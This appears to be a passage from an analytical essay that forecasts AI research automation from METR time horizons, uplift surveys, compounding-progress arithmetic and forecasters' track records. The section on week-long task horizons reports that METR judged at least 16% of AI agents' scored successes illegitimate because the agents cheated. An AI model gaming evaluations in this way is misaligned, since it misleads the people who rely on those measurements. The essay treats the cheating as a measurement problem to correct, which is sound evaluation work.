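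| Share automated | Uplift | Date at 0.88 logits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 1.6x | early 2026 |
| 50% | 2x | August 2026 |
| 90% | 10x | early 2029 |
| 95% | 20x | around the start of 2030 |
| 99% | 100x | late 2031 |

This is the same curve as in the three-parameter model. Subtracting 1 from Kwa's formula gives uplift − 1 = f / (1 − f), and the logarithm of that is the logit of f. So if the logit rises at a constant rate, uplift − 1 grows exponentially. At 0.88 logits a year, it doubles every 9.5 months.

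In Kwa's example, uplift reaches 2x in August 2026, and Kokotajlo also starts from 2x in that month. Kwa's is the stronger claim because Kwa's uplift covers all research work, while Kokotajlo's covers only coding. Kokotajlo's date for 20x is about a year and a half earlier only because uplift doubles every five months in his model, instead of every 9.5 months in Kwa's.

Kwa's rate depends on two rough estimates a year apart. If AI had automated 45% of the work in early 2026 instead of 37.5%, the same calculation would put 99% automation in early 2030. If it had automated 25% in early 2025 instead of 20%, the date would be late 2034.

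His later work suggests a faster rate. In July he estimated that coding agents alone gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 2.5x. Going from 1.6x to 2.5x in about half a year implies a doubling time of 4.5 months, and continuing at that rate would lead to 99% automation in autumn 2028. The two estimates come from different methods, and the second covers only Anthropic, so this is weak evidence about the growth rate. But it shows that the 2032 date could easily move by three years.

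### Dates after METR's November report

METR's report on Anthropic gave forecasters a new way to check their models. The AI Futures Project took it to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the fastest of the August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

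One response was to keep only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7x speed-up. In those futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone after the Automated Coder, was February 2027. The date became later when the simulations also had to match a 1.2x speed-up in May, because the two figures together implied slower growth than most of the selected futures had.

This filtering relies heavily on one uncertain number. METR would not have been surprised if the total acceleration were only 1.3x. In that case, the forecasters would have discarded most of the simulations that were right. And if the model gave the true outcome less than a 4% chance, the model is probably wrong somewhere, and the few runs that matched may have done so for the wrong reasons.

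The same forecasters also fitted an exponential to the trend in staff-reported labour uplift and extended it, which predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher in mid-2028. They thought an exponential might be too cautious, but that the self-reports might be too high.

Another of their methods uses the increase in uplift per ECI point. Taking the staff reports at face value, that increase must itself have been growing recently, and if it continues to grow linearly, the milestone arrives in December 2027. If AI had automated almost nothing a year earlier, the forecast becomes July 2027. A lower estimate of past uplift gives an earlier date because more of today's speed-up must then have happened within the past year.

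### Cotra's compounding extrapolation

These extrapolations mostly leave out the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which then produces better AI sooner. Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation that includes this loop leads to superintelligence within about a year of November 2026. Tom Davidson's toy model, which Lifland and colleagues also used, gives about the same date if software improvements alone can sustain the loop.

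A simplified calculation shows how strong the feedback has to be. At twice its old pace, Anthropic makes a year's worth of old-pace progress in six months. Suppose that progress doubles the pace again, so that the next year's worth takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on. The total time approaches 12 months however many years' worth of progress are needed. With weaker feedback, the result is quite different:

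| Time for each year's worth of progress, compared with the one before | Old-pace progress in the next 12 months | Progress becomes unlimited after |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 years | never |
| 10% less | 2.1 years | 5 years |
| 30% less | 2.6 years | 20 months |
| 50% less | no limit | 12 months |

(Real progress can't be unlimited, but superintelligence would arrive at some point before the date in the last column.)

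METR's main figure of 1.9x is an average since October 2025. It fits a single jump to a faster pace as well as a pace that is still rising, so we can't tell from it which row is right. The AI Futures Project's figures of 1.2x in May and 1.7x in November imply a rising pace. In those six months Anthropic made roughly as much progress as it would have made in a year at the old pace, and AI's contribution to the pace rose by a factor of 1.4. That corresponds to the 30% row and a date of mid-2028.

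The choice of curve matters here too. AI's extra contribution went from 0.2 to 0.7, a factor of 3.5. If it grew by that factor every six months, progress in November 2027 would be almost ten times as fast as it was before AI. Two rough estimates are not enough to tell which of these curves is correct.

For the process to keep accelerating, AI has to add research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of algorithms also doubles the effective amount of AI labour. Research then speeds up if the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much effort, but slows down if it takes three times as much. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software has probably been improving fast enough to meet this condition, and that AI that could fully automate its own development might then produce dramatically better systems within months,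 even without more chips.

That condition is about AI that can do all of the research, but staff told METR that today's models mostly assist people. As long as people still do part of the research, that part will limit how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

A shortage of chips for experiments is probably the most serious obstacle. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labour, doubling the speed of algorithmic research without more chips requires a 3.5-fold increase in labour uplift. If uplift is now 10x, as Cotra estimates, it would have to reach 35x for the next doubling and about 120x for the one after, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. In the fastest row of the table, the first increase has to happen within six months and the second within another three. The staff surveys show uplift roughly doubling between mid-2026 and October, which may not be fast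 enough.

Training also takes time. Many better algorithms help only after the company has trained a new model with them, and the AI Futures Project found in August that including this step made very fast progress less likely. If every round in the simplified calculation took at least three months, the next 12 months would bring as much progress as three years at the old pace, and there would be no runaway.

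METR looked for such obstacles at Anthropic. It found no evidence that algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would be a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, as thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR was not confident in this conclusion, its understanding changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra thinks the most urgent need is for more and better concrete evidence.

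## Do the methods together narrow the uncertainty?

Time horizon and uplift have different weak points. METR has measured horizons for long enough that forecasters have a fair idea of their level and growth rate, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. Uplift has a clearer target, but estimates of its current value and growth rate come mostly from surveys. Using both methods narrows the uncertainty somewhat, though by less than the agreement between their forecast dates suggests.

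### Where each method's uncertainty comes from

Both methods need a current value, a target and a doubling time. The table changes one of these at a time. The starting case for horizons has a current value of 16 hours, a target of one work-year and a doubling time of 3.6 months, which gives a wait of 25 months. The starting case for uplift uses Kokotajlo's current value of 2x, target of 20x and doubling time of 5 months, which gives a wait of 21 months.

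| Term | Range for horizons | Effect on the date | Range for uplift | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | 3.6 doublings, as for Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 months | 1.2x to 4x | 20 months |
| Doubling time | 3.6 to 7 months | 24 months | 3.5 to 9.5 months | 25 months |
| Target | work-month to 125 work-years | 38 months | 20x to 32x | 3.5 months |

The target time horizon adds the most uncertainty. The 125 work-years is Lifland's median requirement, according to a reader who quoted the model's documentation to the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo's is one work-year. According to the AI Futures Project, he lowered it from three in spring 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone moves his forecast for the Automated Coder six months earlier.

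The target could be lower still. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra points out that very long projects mostly consist of shorter ones, which is why companies can split them among a team. If AI managers could split any project finely enough, an AI that consistently handled 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months.

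If growth is superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, the gap between reaching a time horizon of one work-month and reaching one of 125 work-years shrinks from 38 months to 17, but the forecaster then has to justify the 10% figure.

Uplift looks much better on this count, partly because the range in the table is too narrow. The 20x and 32x figures both come from the AI Futures Project. The date moves by 23 months over the wider range of 5x to 100x, which is still much less than 38 months.

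For uplift, uncertainty about the growth rate is the bigger problem. If the excess over 1x doubles every 10 months instead of every five, the wait doubles from 21 months to 42. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made their work 1.3x as valuable in March 2025 and 2x as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5x for March 2027. Their estimates for 2025 and 2026 imply that the excess doubles every seven months, but their forecast implies a doubling time of 20 months, and at that rate uplift wouldn't reach 20x until 2033. Most of these workers don't work on frontier models, so the survey is weak evidence about Anthropic, but it shows how much the estimate depends on who is asked.

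The estimate of current uplift also depends on how uplift is defined. In early 2026, the AI Futures Model assumed that having AI was equivalent to having 1.8 times as many software engineers, or to making the existing engineers √1.8 (about 1.34) times as fast. Mixing up the two numbers shifts the forecast date by six months.

METR's horizons have a similar problem, because they are measured on METR's tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that AI would reach a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. October's success rates on OpenAI's internal work imply a horizon of about two hours. The 13 months in the table covers only the statistical error on METR's task suite.

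If the ranges in the table are about equally likely to contain the truth and their errors are unrelated, a forecaster can combine the ranges by adding their squares and taking the square root. The total is 47 months for horizons and 32 for uplift, or 40 with the wider range for uplift's target. The ranges are rough judgements, so the exact totals mean little. But if the target were left out for both methods, uplift would be the less certain one.

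### Does uplift give a tighter forecast?

The AI Futures Project gave uplift the most weight in August because uplift has a clearer target and because the project expects uplift minus 1 to stay closer to exponential growth than time horizons will. It acknowledges that horizons are easier to measure.

Half a year earlier, one of its own forecasters, almost certainly Lifland, had doubted that uplift would give much tighter intervals. He was replying to Kwa, who had presented a simpler timelines model. He thought there was very little evidence about how large uplift was or what kind of curve it followed. He found it more plausible that uplift would do as well as horizons or slightly better, and said that better data could change this in a year or two. The reply can be attributed to Lifland because it described the AI Futures Model as the writer's own, and Kwa's answer referred to his 125-year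 requirement.

Kwa's answer shows how forecasters could combine the two measurements. Suppose AI had automated at most 20% of AI research in early 2025 and 37.5% a year later, while horizons grew about eightfold. If every further eightfold increase moves automation equally far along its logistic curve, AI will have automated 95% of the research when horizons reach about 14 years. That is about three doublings short of Lifland's 125 years. Kwa thought this already counted against dates as late as 2049. Lifland doubted there was enough evidence to assume a logistic curve. Kwa agreed that forecasters needed better data, but pointed out that the AI Futures Model also assumes a logistic curve for the share of coding that is automated, which nobody can measure any better than uplift.

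The same conversion with the August numbers gives a shorter target. If horizons have kept doubling every 3.6 months since spring, they were about 35 hours in mid-August. Over the 21 months that Kokotajlo estimates until uplift reaches 20x, they would double another 5.9 times, to about 2,100 hours, or roughly one work-year. This is close to the requirement he chose by intuition, although his is for 80% reliability and this one is for 50%.

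But the result depends heavily on how fast uplift is growing. If uplift doubles every 3.5 months, the target horizon is under four work-months, and if it doubles every 9.5 months, the target is about 41 work-years. That range covers seven doublings instead of the original 10.5, so uplift data does narrow the horizon target. The narrower target isn't independent evidence about the date, because it was calculated from the uplift forecast.

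The conversion does let forecasters replace a guess about the distant future with something researchers can measure now, which is how much uplift rises with each doubling of time horizons. Lifland objected that there is very little evidence about uplift or its trend, and the survey data has not really resolved that objection.

### Similar dates from three anchors

In August, the AI Futures Project made three separate forecasts of when the Automated Coder would arrive, one each from time horizons, uplift and revenue, and got similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck by this and, because he had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied, took the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident.

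Three independent estimates would justify that. If they are equally uncertain, the error of their average is 1/√3 of the error of each, which makes the range 42% narrower. If their errors are correlated, the fraction is

√((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With ρ = 0.7 the range is only 11% narrower. Nobody has measured ρ for these anchors, but there are good reasons to think it is high.

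All three methods use the same forecast of compute and staff, so if the compute forecast is too low, all three dates are too late. Halstead noted that the input data had not changed since December and that he now expected more spending on chips. Kokotajlo also chose all the inputs to his three forecasts, and an impression of how close AI is to replacing programmers could easily influence his choice of the required horizon, uplift and revenue. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift numbers.

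The forecasters also borrow from each other. Kokotajlo's estimate of current uplift draws on a private figure from Greenblatt, who put the labour uplift for AI research at 1.7x. Kokotajlo also defers partly to Greenblatt and Lifland on the doubling time. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes Kwa's model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so it is not an outside check either.

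The project's own method of combining the anchors doesn't narrow the uncertainty. It takes a weighted mixture, so each simulated future uses only one anchor, and a mixture of three similar distributions is about as wide as each of them. Any extra confidence has to come from the forecaster's judgement, and the team's judgements differed. Kokotajlo narrowed his forecast slightly, while Halstead thought the model's 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%.

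The final forecasts differed much more between people than between anchors, as the percentiles published by Lifland and colleagues show:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three had the same data and model. They agree within five months on the early end of the range but differ by forty years on the late end. This makes sense because the late end covers futures in which the trends break down, and none of the anchors helps forecast those. Lifland allows for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, and both mostly push dates later.

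A reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for Top-Expert-Dominating AI had not moved closer together either, even though Kokotajlo's median was now less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. If the measurements removed much of the uncertainty, the forecasts of two people who work together and share all their evidence should be converging.

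The methods did converge in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues reported that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they again listed several methods with similar results. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the parameters. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research and development AI has automated gave late 2027. The other simple methods gave dates as late as mid-2028. But much of the evidence behind these methods comes from Anthropic, through staff reports, its own automation figures or METR's assessment, so an error there would affect most of the dates at once.

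### A larger uplift should bend the horizon trend

Horizons offer a partial check on uplift. If AI makes researchers much more productive, models should improve faster, and horizons should start doubling more quickly. A reader raised this with Kwa in early 2026, when Kwa suggested that uplift at the leading company might already be 2x. The reader's model assumes that horizons depend on training compute and the efficiency of algorithms, and that better algorithms come from labour and experiments. In the long run,

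growth rate of horizon = old growth rate + δ × r × growth rate of uplift

where δ is how strongly horizons respond to effective compute and r is how strongly extra labour improves algorithms. What matters here is the growth of uplift and not its level. A single jump in uplift steepens the trend for a while, but new ideas get harder to find and the growth rate drifts back. The trend stays steeper only if uplift keeps rising.

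The immediate effect of a jump is easier to quantify. Kwa's basic estimate for Anthropic in July was a researcher uplift of 2.83x, which he calculates makes research 1.77 times as fast. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, as Redwood Research estimates, overall progress is then about 1.5 times as fast, and a doubling time of 4.4 months falls to 2.9 months.

To run the check backwards, a forecaster needs to know how fast horizons would be growing without AI's help, and that rate depends on the period used. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the longer history. The table compares each with METR's latest figure of 3.6 months and applies the same formulas in reverse.

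| Baseline | Doubling time | Speed-up since then | Implied researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 135 days | 1.2x | 1.7x |
| 2024 | 185 days | 1.7x | 3.6x |
| Long-run average | 210 days | 1.9x | 4.8x |

The 2025 baseline is probably the fairest. Horizon growth had already sped up by 2025, when AI was still slowing down the developers in METR's first trial, so uplift probably didn't cause the speedup. On that baseline, the horizon trend supports an uplift of around 2x, and the estimates from staff surveys look too high. An uplift of 10x would make progress 2.7 times as fast, so without AI's help horizons would now double every 9.7 months, which is slower than in any of Greenblatt's periods.

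At least two things could resolve this. Cotra's 10x figure allows for ideas getting harder to find, which these formulas leave out. Better algorithms also take time to reach the models that METR tests, so the latest trend may reflect uplift from several months earlier.

Kwa replied to the reader that several things could hide the bend. METR's measurements might be too noisy, or the one-off gains from reinforcement learning might have faded just as uplift replaced them, leaving the slope unchanged. The noise is large enough to hide it. Six months after a shift from a 4.4-month to a 2.9-month doubling time, horizons would be only 1.6 times as long as on the old trend, while the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12. The check can provide evidence against very large values of uplift, but it can't yet distinguish 1.5x from 3x.

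### The track record

The AI Futures Project's published forecasts show how much its dates have changed. Its April 2025 dates are for the wider takeoff described in AI 2027, and its later dates are for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | early 2030s |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
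| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's median was later than the scenario from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that his median had moved to 2028 while the team was writing, but that 2027 remained his most likely year. In December he said things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Every update since then has moved the dates earlier. The largest change came in November, when Lifland went from a median of January 2030 for the Automated Coder to expecting a more advanced milestone in 2027.

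Forecasts should change with the evidence, but if a forecast's original range was about right, its median should rarely move by more than two years in three months. Either METR's estimate is too high or the ranges in the August forecasts were too narrow.

In December 2025, a reader asked whether a year of new data would reduce the uncertainty. The forecasters expected it would on average, but warned that evidence for later dates could increase it, because compute and staff will grow more slowly in later years and small differences will then add more time. By August, Lifland's 80% range had narrowed from 2027–2085 to 2027–2070, almost entirely at the late end.

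The project also grades AI 2027 against events. In spring 2026 it found progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70% to 90%. Kokotajlo used 75%, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, and noted that 60% would put it in early 2028. He counts this as further support for his other dates, but it is hardly independent evidence, since the same team wrote the scenario, chose the measures and estimated some of the values.

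The average also hides large differences. The blog Second Thoughts noted that in the 65% grade, uplift was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted, while benchmark scores and data centre construction raised the average. Part of that shortfall arose because the team had lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's start. Revenue was above the prediction. AI 2027 had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic at about $65 billion. By November the project thought that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The measure closest to the milestone had gone from furthest behind to ahead within the year, probably as much because uplift is hard to estimate as because of changes in AI.

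Shorter-term forecasts are easier to score. In late 2025 a METR researcher polled about a dozen colleagues on the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. On average they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32, which implies a median of a little over 20 hours. One reader objected that this was far above the trend. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours by spring 2026. If horizons kept doubling at the latest rate, they would be near 90 hours by the end of the year, though METR's old suite might not be able to measure them.

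Cotra made a similar forecast on January 14, 2026. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance to a value between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she published a new guess of over 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence. Her original range for a year of progress was narrower than the uncertainty in METR's measurement of Opus 4.6. It covered 1.4 doublings, while METR's confidence interval, scaled down to the same 60%, covers about 1.6.

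Todd's scoring suggests that most of the misses had the same cause. Horizons had been growing faster since 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether that would last, so he often picked numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. Most forecasters on the panel he joined expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. He had predicted six hours, and he considers that forecast on track. Company leaders were the main group to expect progress too soon. By his estimate, what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

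Some forecasts were close, and progress was slower than some arguments had suggested. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for a set of 2025 benchmarks was mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. Their one large miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%. In early 2025, Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for progress so fast that the time horizon might reach eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours, and AI reached eight hours about half a year later, with Claude Opus 4.6.

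These results suggest that forecasters should put more weight on the recent growth rate and widen their ranges. They don't show what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, because no company has built one yet. A forecaster who had correctly predicted every horizon since 2025 could still get the date wrong by three years by requiring a horizon of 125 work-years when one work-month would have been enough.

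## Which future data would tell the methods apart

Forecasts based on time horizons and on uplift currently give similar dates for the Automated Coder, but the dates will diverge if either trend changes. The most useful new data would be repeated measurements of uplift in the same people, using the same method. No AI company has published such a series.

### Repeated uplift readings

Suppose coding uplift is 2x today, as Kokotajlo estimated in August. The table shows what the next readings should be for three doubling times of (uplift - 1). The ranges allow each reading to be too high or too low by a factor of up to 1.3.

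| Doubling time | Uplift after 6 months | Range | Uplift after 12 months | Range | Wait until 20x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 6.3x | 4.8x to 8.2x | 29x | 22x to 38x | 11 months |
| 5 months | 3.3x | 2.5x to 4.3x | 6.3x | 4.8x to 8.2x | 21 months |
| 10 months | 2.5x | 1.9x to 3.3x | 3.3x | 2.5x to 4.3x | 42 months |

After six months, a reading with a 30% error can separate the fastest case from the other two, but not the five-month case from the ten-month case, because a reading of 3x fits both. After a year, none of the ranges overlap.

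That assumes today's 2x is exact. If the first reading could also be 30% off either way, a rise from 2x to 3.3x fits anything from a doubling time of 2.3 months to no growth at all. But if the same people answer the same question both times, much of the error should be the same. The true doubling time is 4.0 months if both readings are 30% too high, and 5.8 months if both are 30% too low. So, at least for measuring growth, a method's consistency matters more than its accuracy.

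OpenAI has already asked a question that would suit such a series. It asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports 101 respondents.

If 60% of a team gets as much done with agents as the whole team does without them, uplift is 1/0.6, or 1.67x. The compute answer implies about 1.3x under Redwood Research's exponents. Both are far below the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported. However, people may be reluctant to trade away their colleagues, which would make the 1.67x figure too low.

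If OpenAI asks the headcount question again after six months, the answer should rise to about 60% if uplift's excess over 1x doubles every five months, but only to 50% if it doubles every ten. The question will become less useful as AI improves, because doubling uplift from 10x to 20x raises the answer only from 90% to 95%. Answering it also requires people who remember working without agents, and companies will have fewer of them each year.

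### Trials that compare AI models

METR's earlier trials had problems because developers didn't want to work without AI. A trial can avoid them by giving some people the newest model and others an older one, as METR did in its pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Such a trial measures the ratio between two uplifts. If uplift goes from 2x to 3.3x in six months, people with the newer model should work 1.65 times as fast as people with the older one. If uplift starts at 2x and its excess over 1x doubles every ten months, the ratio should be about 1.25. But a similar ratio, about 1.2, could also mean that uplift started at 1.2x and the excess doubled every five months. To distinguish these cases, researchers need at least one reliable comparison with people who have no AI.

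The models being compared also have to be close in age. In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a 2024 model plus the help of a mid-career engineer, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). People with that preference would probably also refuse to use a two-year-old model. Experimenters could instead compare each model with the one before it and multiply the ratios. If each ratio has an independent error of 10%, the product of four has an error of about 20%.

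*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. Comparing the last two groups would test the weakest assumption in the uplift method, that an uplift of about 20x means a company could do without its programmers. The 20x figure would be too high if AI alone matched the mixed teams when uplift was 6x, and too low if people still improved the results at 30x.

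Chan and colleagues rate these trials as moderately feasible. Recruiting experts is expensive, and differences between the people in each trial make results hard to compare over time. Where researchers already have results for people alone, adding a group of AI agents costs little.

### Where researchers' hours go

Even if a trial showed that coding uplift was exactly 5x, forecasters would not know how much faster the research as a whole was going. That depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between code and the rest of a researcher's work. Records of how researchers spend their time would reveal it, because σ determines whether they code for more or fewer hours as coding gets faster. In the CES model that Kwa used,

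σ = 1 + ln(R₂ / R₁) / ln(g)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the ratios of coding hours to other hours at two dates, and g is how much faster coding became between those dates. The table is for a researcher who used to code for 20 hours of a 40-hour week.

| Coding hours once coding is 5x faster | σ | Researcher uplift at 5x | Researcher uplift if coding reaches 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 | 0 | 1.7x | 1.9x |
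| 12.4 | 0.5 | 1.9x | 2.7x |
| 20 | 1 | 2.2x | 4.5x |
| 33.3 | 2 | 3x | 10.5x |

The elasticity matters more as coding gets faster. At a coding uplift of 20x, researcher uplift could range from 1.9x to 10.5x, depending on the elasticity. The elasticity has little effect on the date of the Automated Coder but a large effect on how quickly AI research speeds up afterwards. Records showing coding hours falling towards seven a week would be strong evidence against forecasts in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

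OpenAI itself has warned that hard-to-automate tasks could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

Chan and colleagues suggest collecting the records with software that tracks researchers' activities automatically, which raises privacy problems. They are mainly interested in how much time people spend overseeing AI. A company doesn't need records from before AI, because the formula works for any two dates. It needs a consistent rule for whether supervising a coding agent counts as coding, and it has to allow for AI speeding up work other than coding. The estimate of σ would also be too high if people coded more because they enjoy working with agents.

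### Horizons on tasks of a week or longer

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from September 2026, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon and shows how many hours the horizon should reach under three trends. In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

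| Months later | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Shrinking from 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 72 | 127 | 133 |
| 12 | 131 | 403 | 576 |
| 18 | 238 | 1,280 | 3,820 |
| 24 | 431 | 4,060 | 55,000 |

Forecasters should be able to detect a slowdown before they can tell exponential from superexponential growth. If horizons go back to doubling every seven months, as *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027, then by September 2027 they would be a third as long as the recent pace implies. Exponential and superexponential growth would still differ by a factor of only 1.4. That gap would reach a factor of three in March 2028, four months after the median date for the Automated Coder in Kokotajlo's August forecast. The result may therefore come too late to help with his forecast, but it would come in time for Lifland's.

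Even a factor of three is hard to measure with few long tasks, as METR's very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. Cheating also causes errors. When METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the scored successes illegitimate, according to Metavert. If a model appears to succeed on half of 16-hour tasks but 16% of those successes are false, its real success rate is 42% and its 50% horizon is closer to 10 hours. That error is larger than the difference between the exponential and superexponential predictions after a year, so people have to check the long runs by hand.

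The shape of the success curve might settle the question sooner. If the curve flattens, as Lifland's argument for superexponential growth implies it will, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons should widen. In spring 2026, METR estimated these horizons at about 12 hours and 1.5 hours for public models, a ratio of eight. According to Metavert, the trends in the two horizons were very similar.

Confirming this on long tasks would be expensive. A model with a 40-hour horizon and a ratio of eight should succeed on 28% of month-long tasks. If the curve flattened until the ratio was 25, the model should succeed on 35%. Reliably distinguishing these two rates takes about 170 independent tasks. One human attempt at each task would cost about $2 million in total at the rates METR has paid, and many of the attempts would fail.

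### When the measurements disagree

The August numbers imply a joint prediction that forecasters can check much sooner. If horizons double every 3.6 months and uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, horizons should reach a work-month (167 hours) around April 2027, and coding uplift should be about 4x at that point.

Suppose horizons reach a work-month on time but uplift is only 2.5x. Uplift minus 1 would then have grown by half while horizons more than quadrupled. If that relationship continues, uplift won't reach 20x until horizons are about 1,500 work-years long, which moves the forecast date from May 2028 to mid-2031. A forecaster who requires a horizon of one work-year would have to explain why AI that meets this requirement helps programmers so little.

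One explanation would be that benchmark gains don't carry over to real work, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Another would be that programmers are spending a growing share of their time on the few coding tasks AI can't do. OpenAI's success rates on internal tasks could help decide between them. If those rates stalled too, Naam would be right. If they kept rising, the tasks AI can't do would be the more likely obstacle, and uplift could rise quickly once AI learned to do them.

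If uplift rises while horizons stall, people may have better tools or may have learned to run more agents at once. Researchers could test this by giving one group last year's model with this year's tools. If that group worked nearly as fast as people with the newest model, most of the gain came from tools and practice. That would count against the uplift method, because an Automated Coder has to work without skilled users. If the newest model made a big difference, the problem would more likely be in the horizon suite, probably because its tasks had become too easy.

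Both measurements could also rise without models improving any faster. OpenAI's 2026 figures fit this pattern a little. Its agents' daily work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays in about five months, an 11-fold increase. But on OpenAI's internal capability index, its best models have improved since August 2025 at only 1.17 times the rate that Epoch AI measured for the field. Under Redwood Research's formula, that corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 1.5x, close to what OpenAI's staff implied when they said what they would trade for their agents.

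This comparison is weak, because the two growth rates come from different versions of the index and most of the period came before the surge in agent use. If capability growth still hasn't sped up by late 2027, the likely reasons would be a shortage of compute for experiments or ideas getting harder to find. The Automated Coder could still arrive on time, but later milestones would take longer than suggested by forecasts that rely on AI speeding up AI research. A slowdown in chip purchases would also be a test. If horizon growth slowed in proportion, as the compute-slowdown model predicts, it would mean that AI labour was not making up for the missing chips.

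### The expenditure horizon

Most uplift estimates rely on self-reports, and time horizons rely on scoring tasks as pass or fail. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measurement that avoids both, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an AI agent working alone would improve something by as much as a person would. Agents tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then get stuck, so they do better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

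METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality on eight chips as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that each further 1% cut in training time takes about 16 hours of labour, worth roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to cover the agents and their experiments, and started them from a record set in March 2026.

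Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300. For that money, the agent and a person would each speed up training by about 1.3%. With $10,000, a person should manage 4%, but Opus 4.8's whole run produced only about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer considered about 60% of that gain worth keeping. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found nothing that held up when checked again. METR concluded that agents working alone had barely affected progress on this problem.

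The dollar figures depend heavily on what human progress costs, which METR estimated only roughly:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. As with uplift surveys, the trend across models should be more reliable than any single value.

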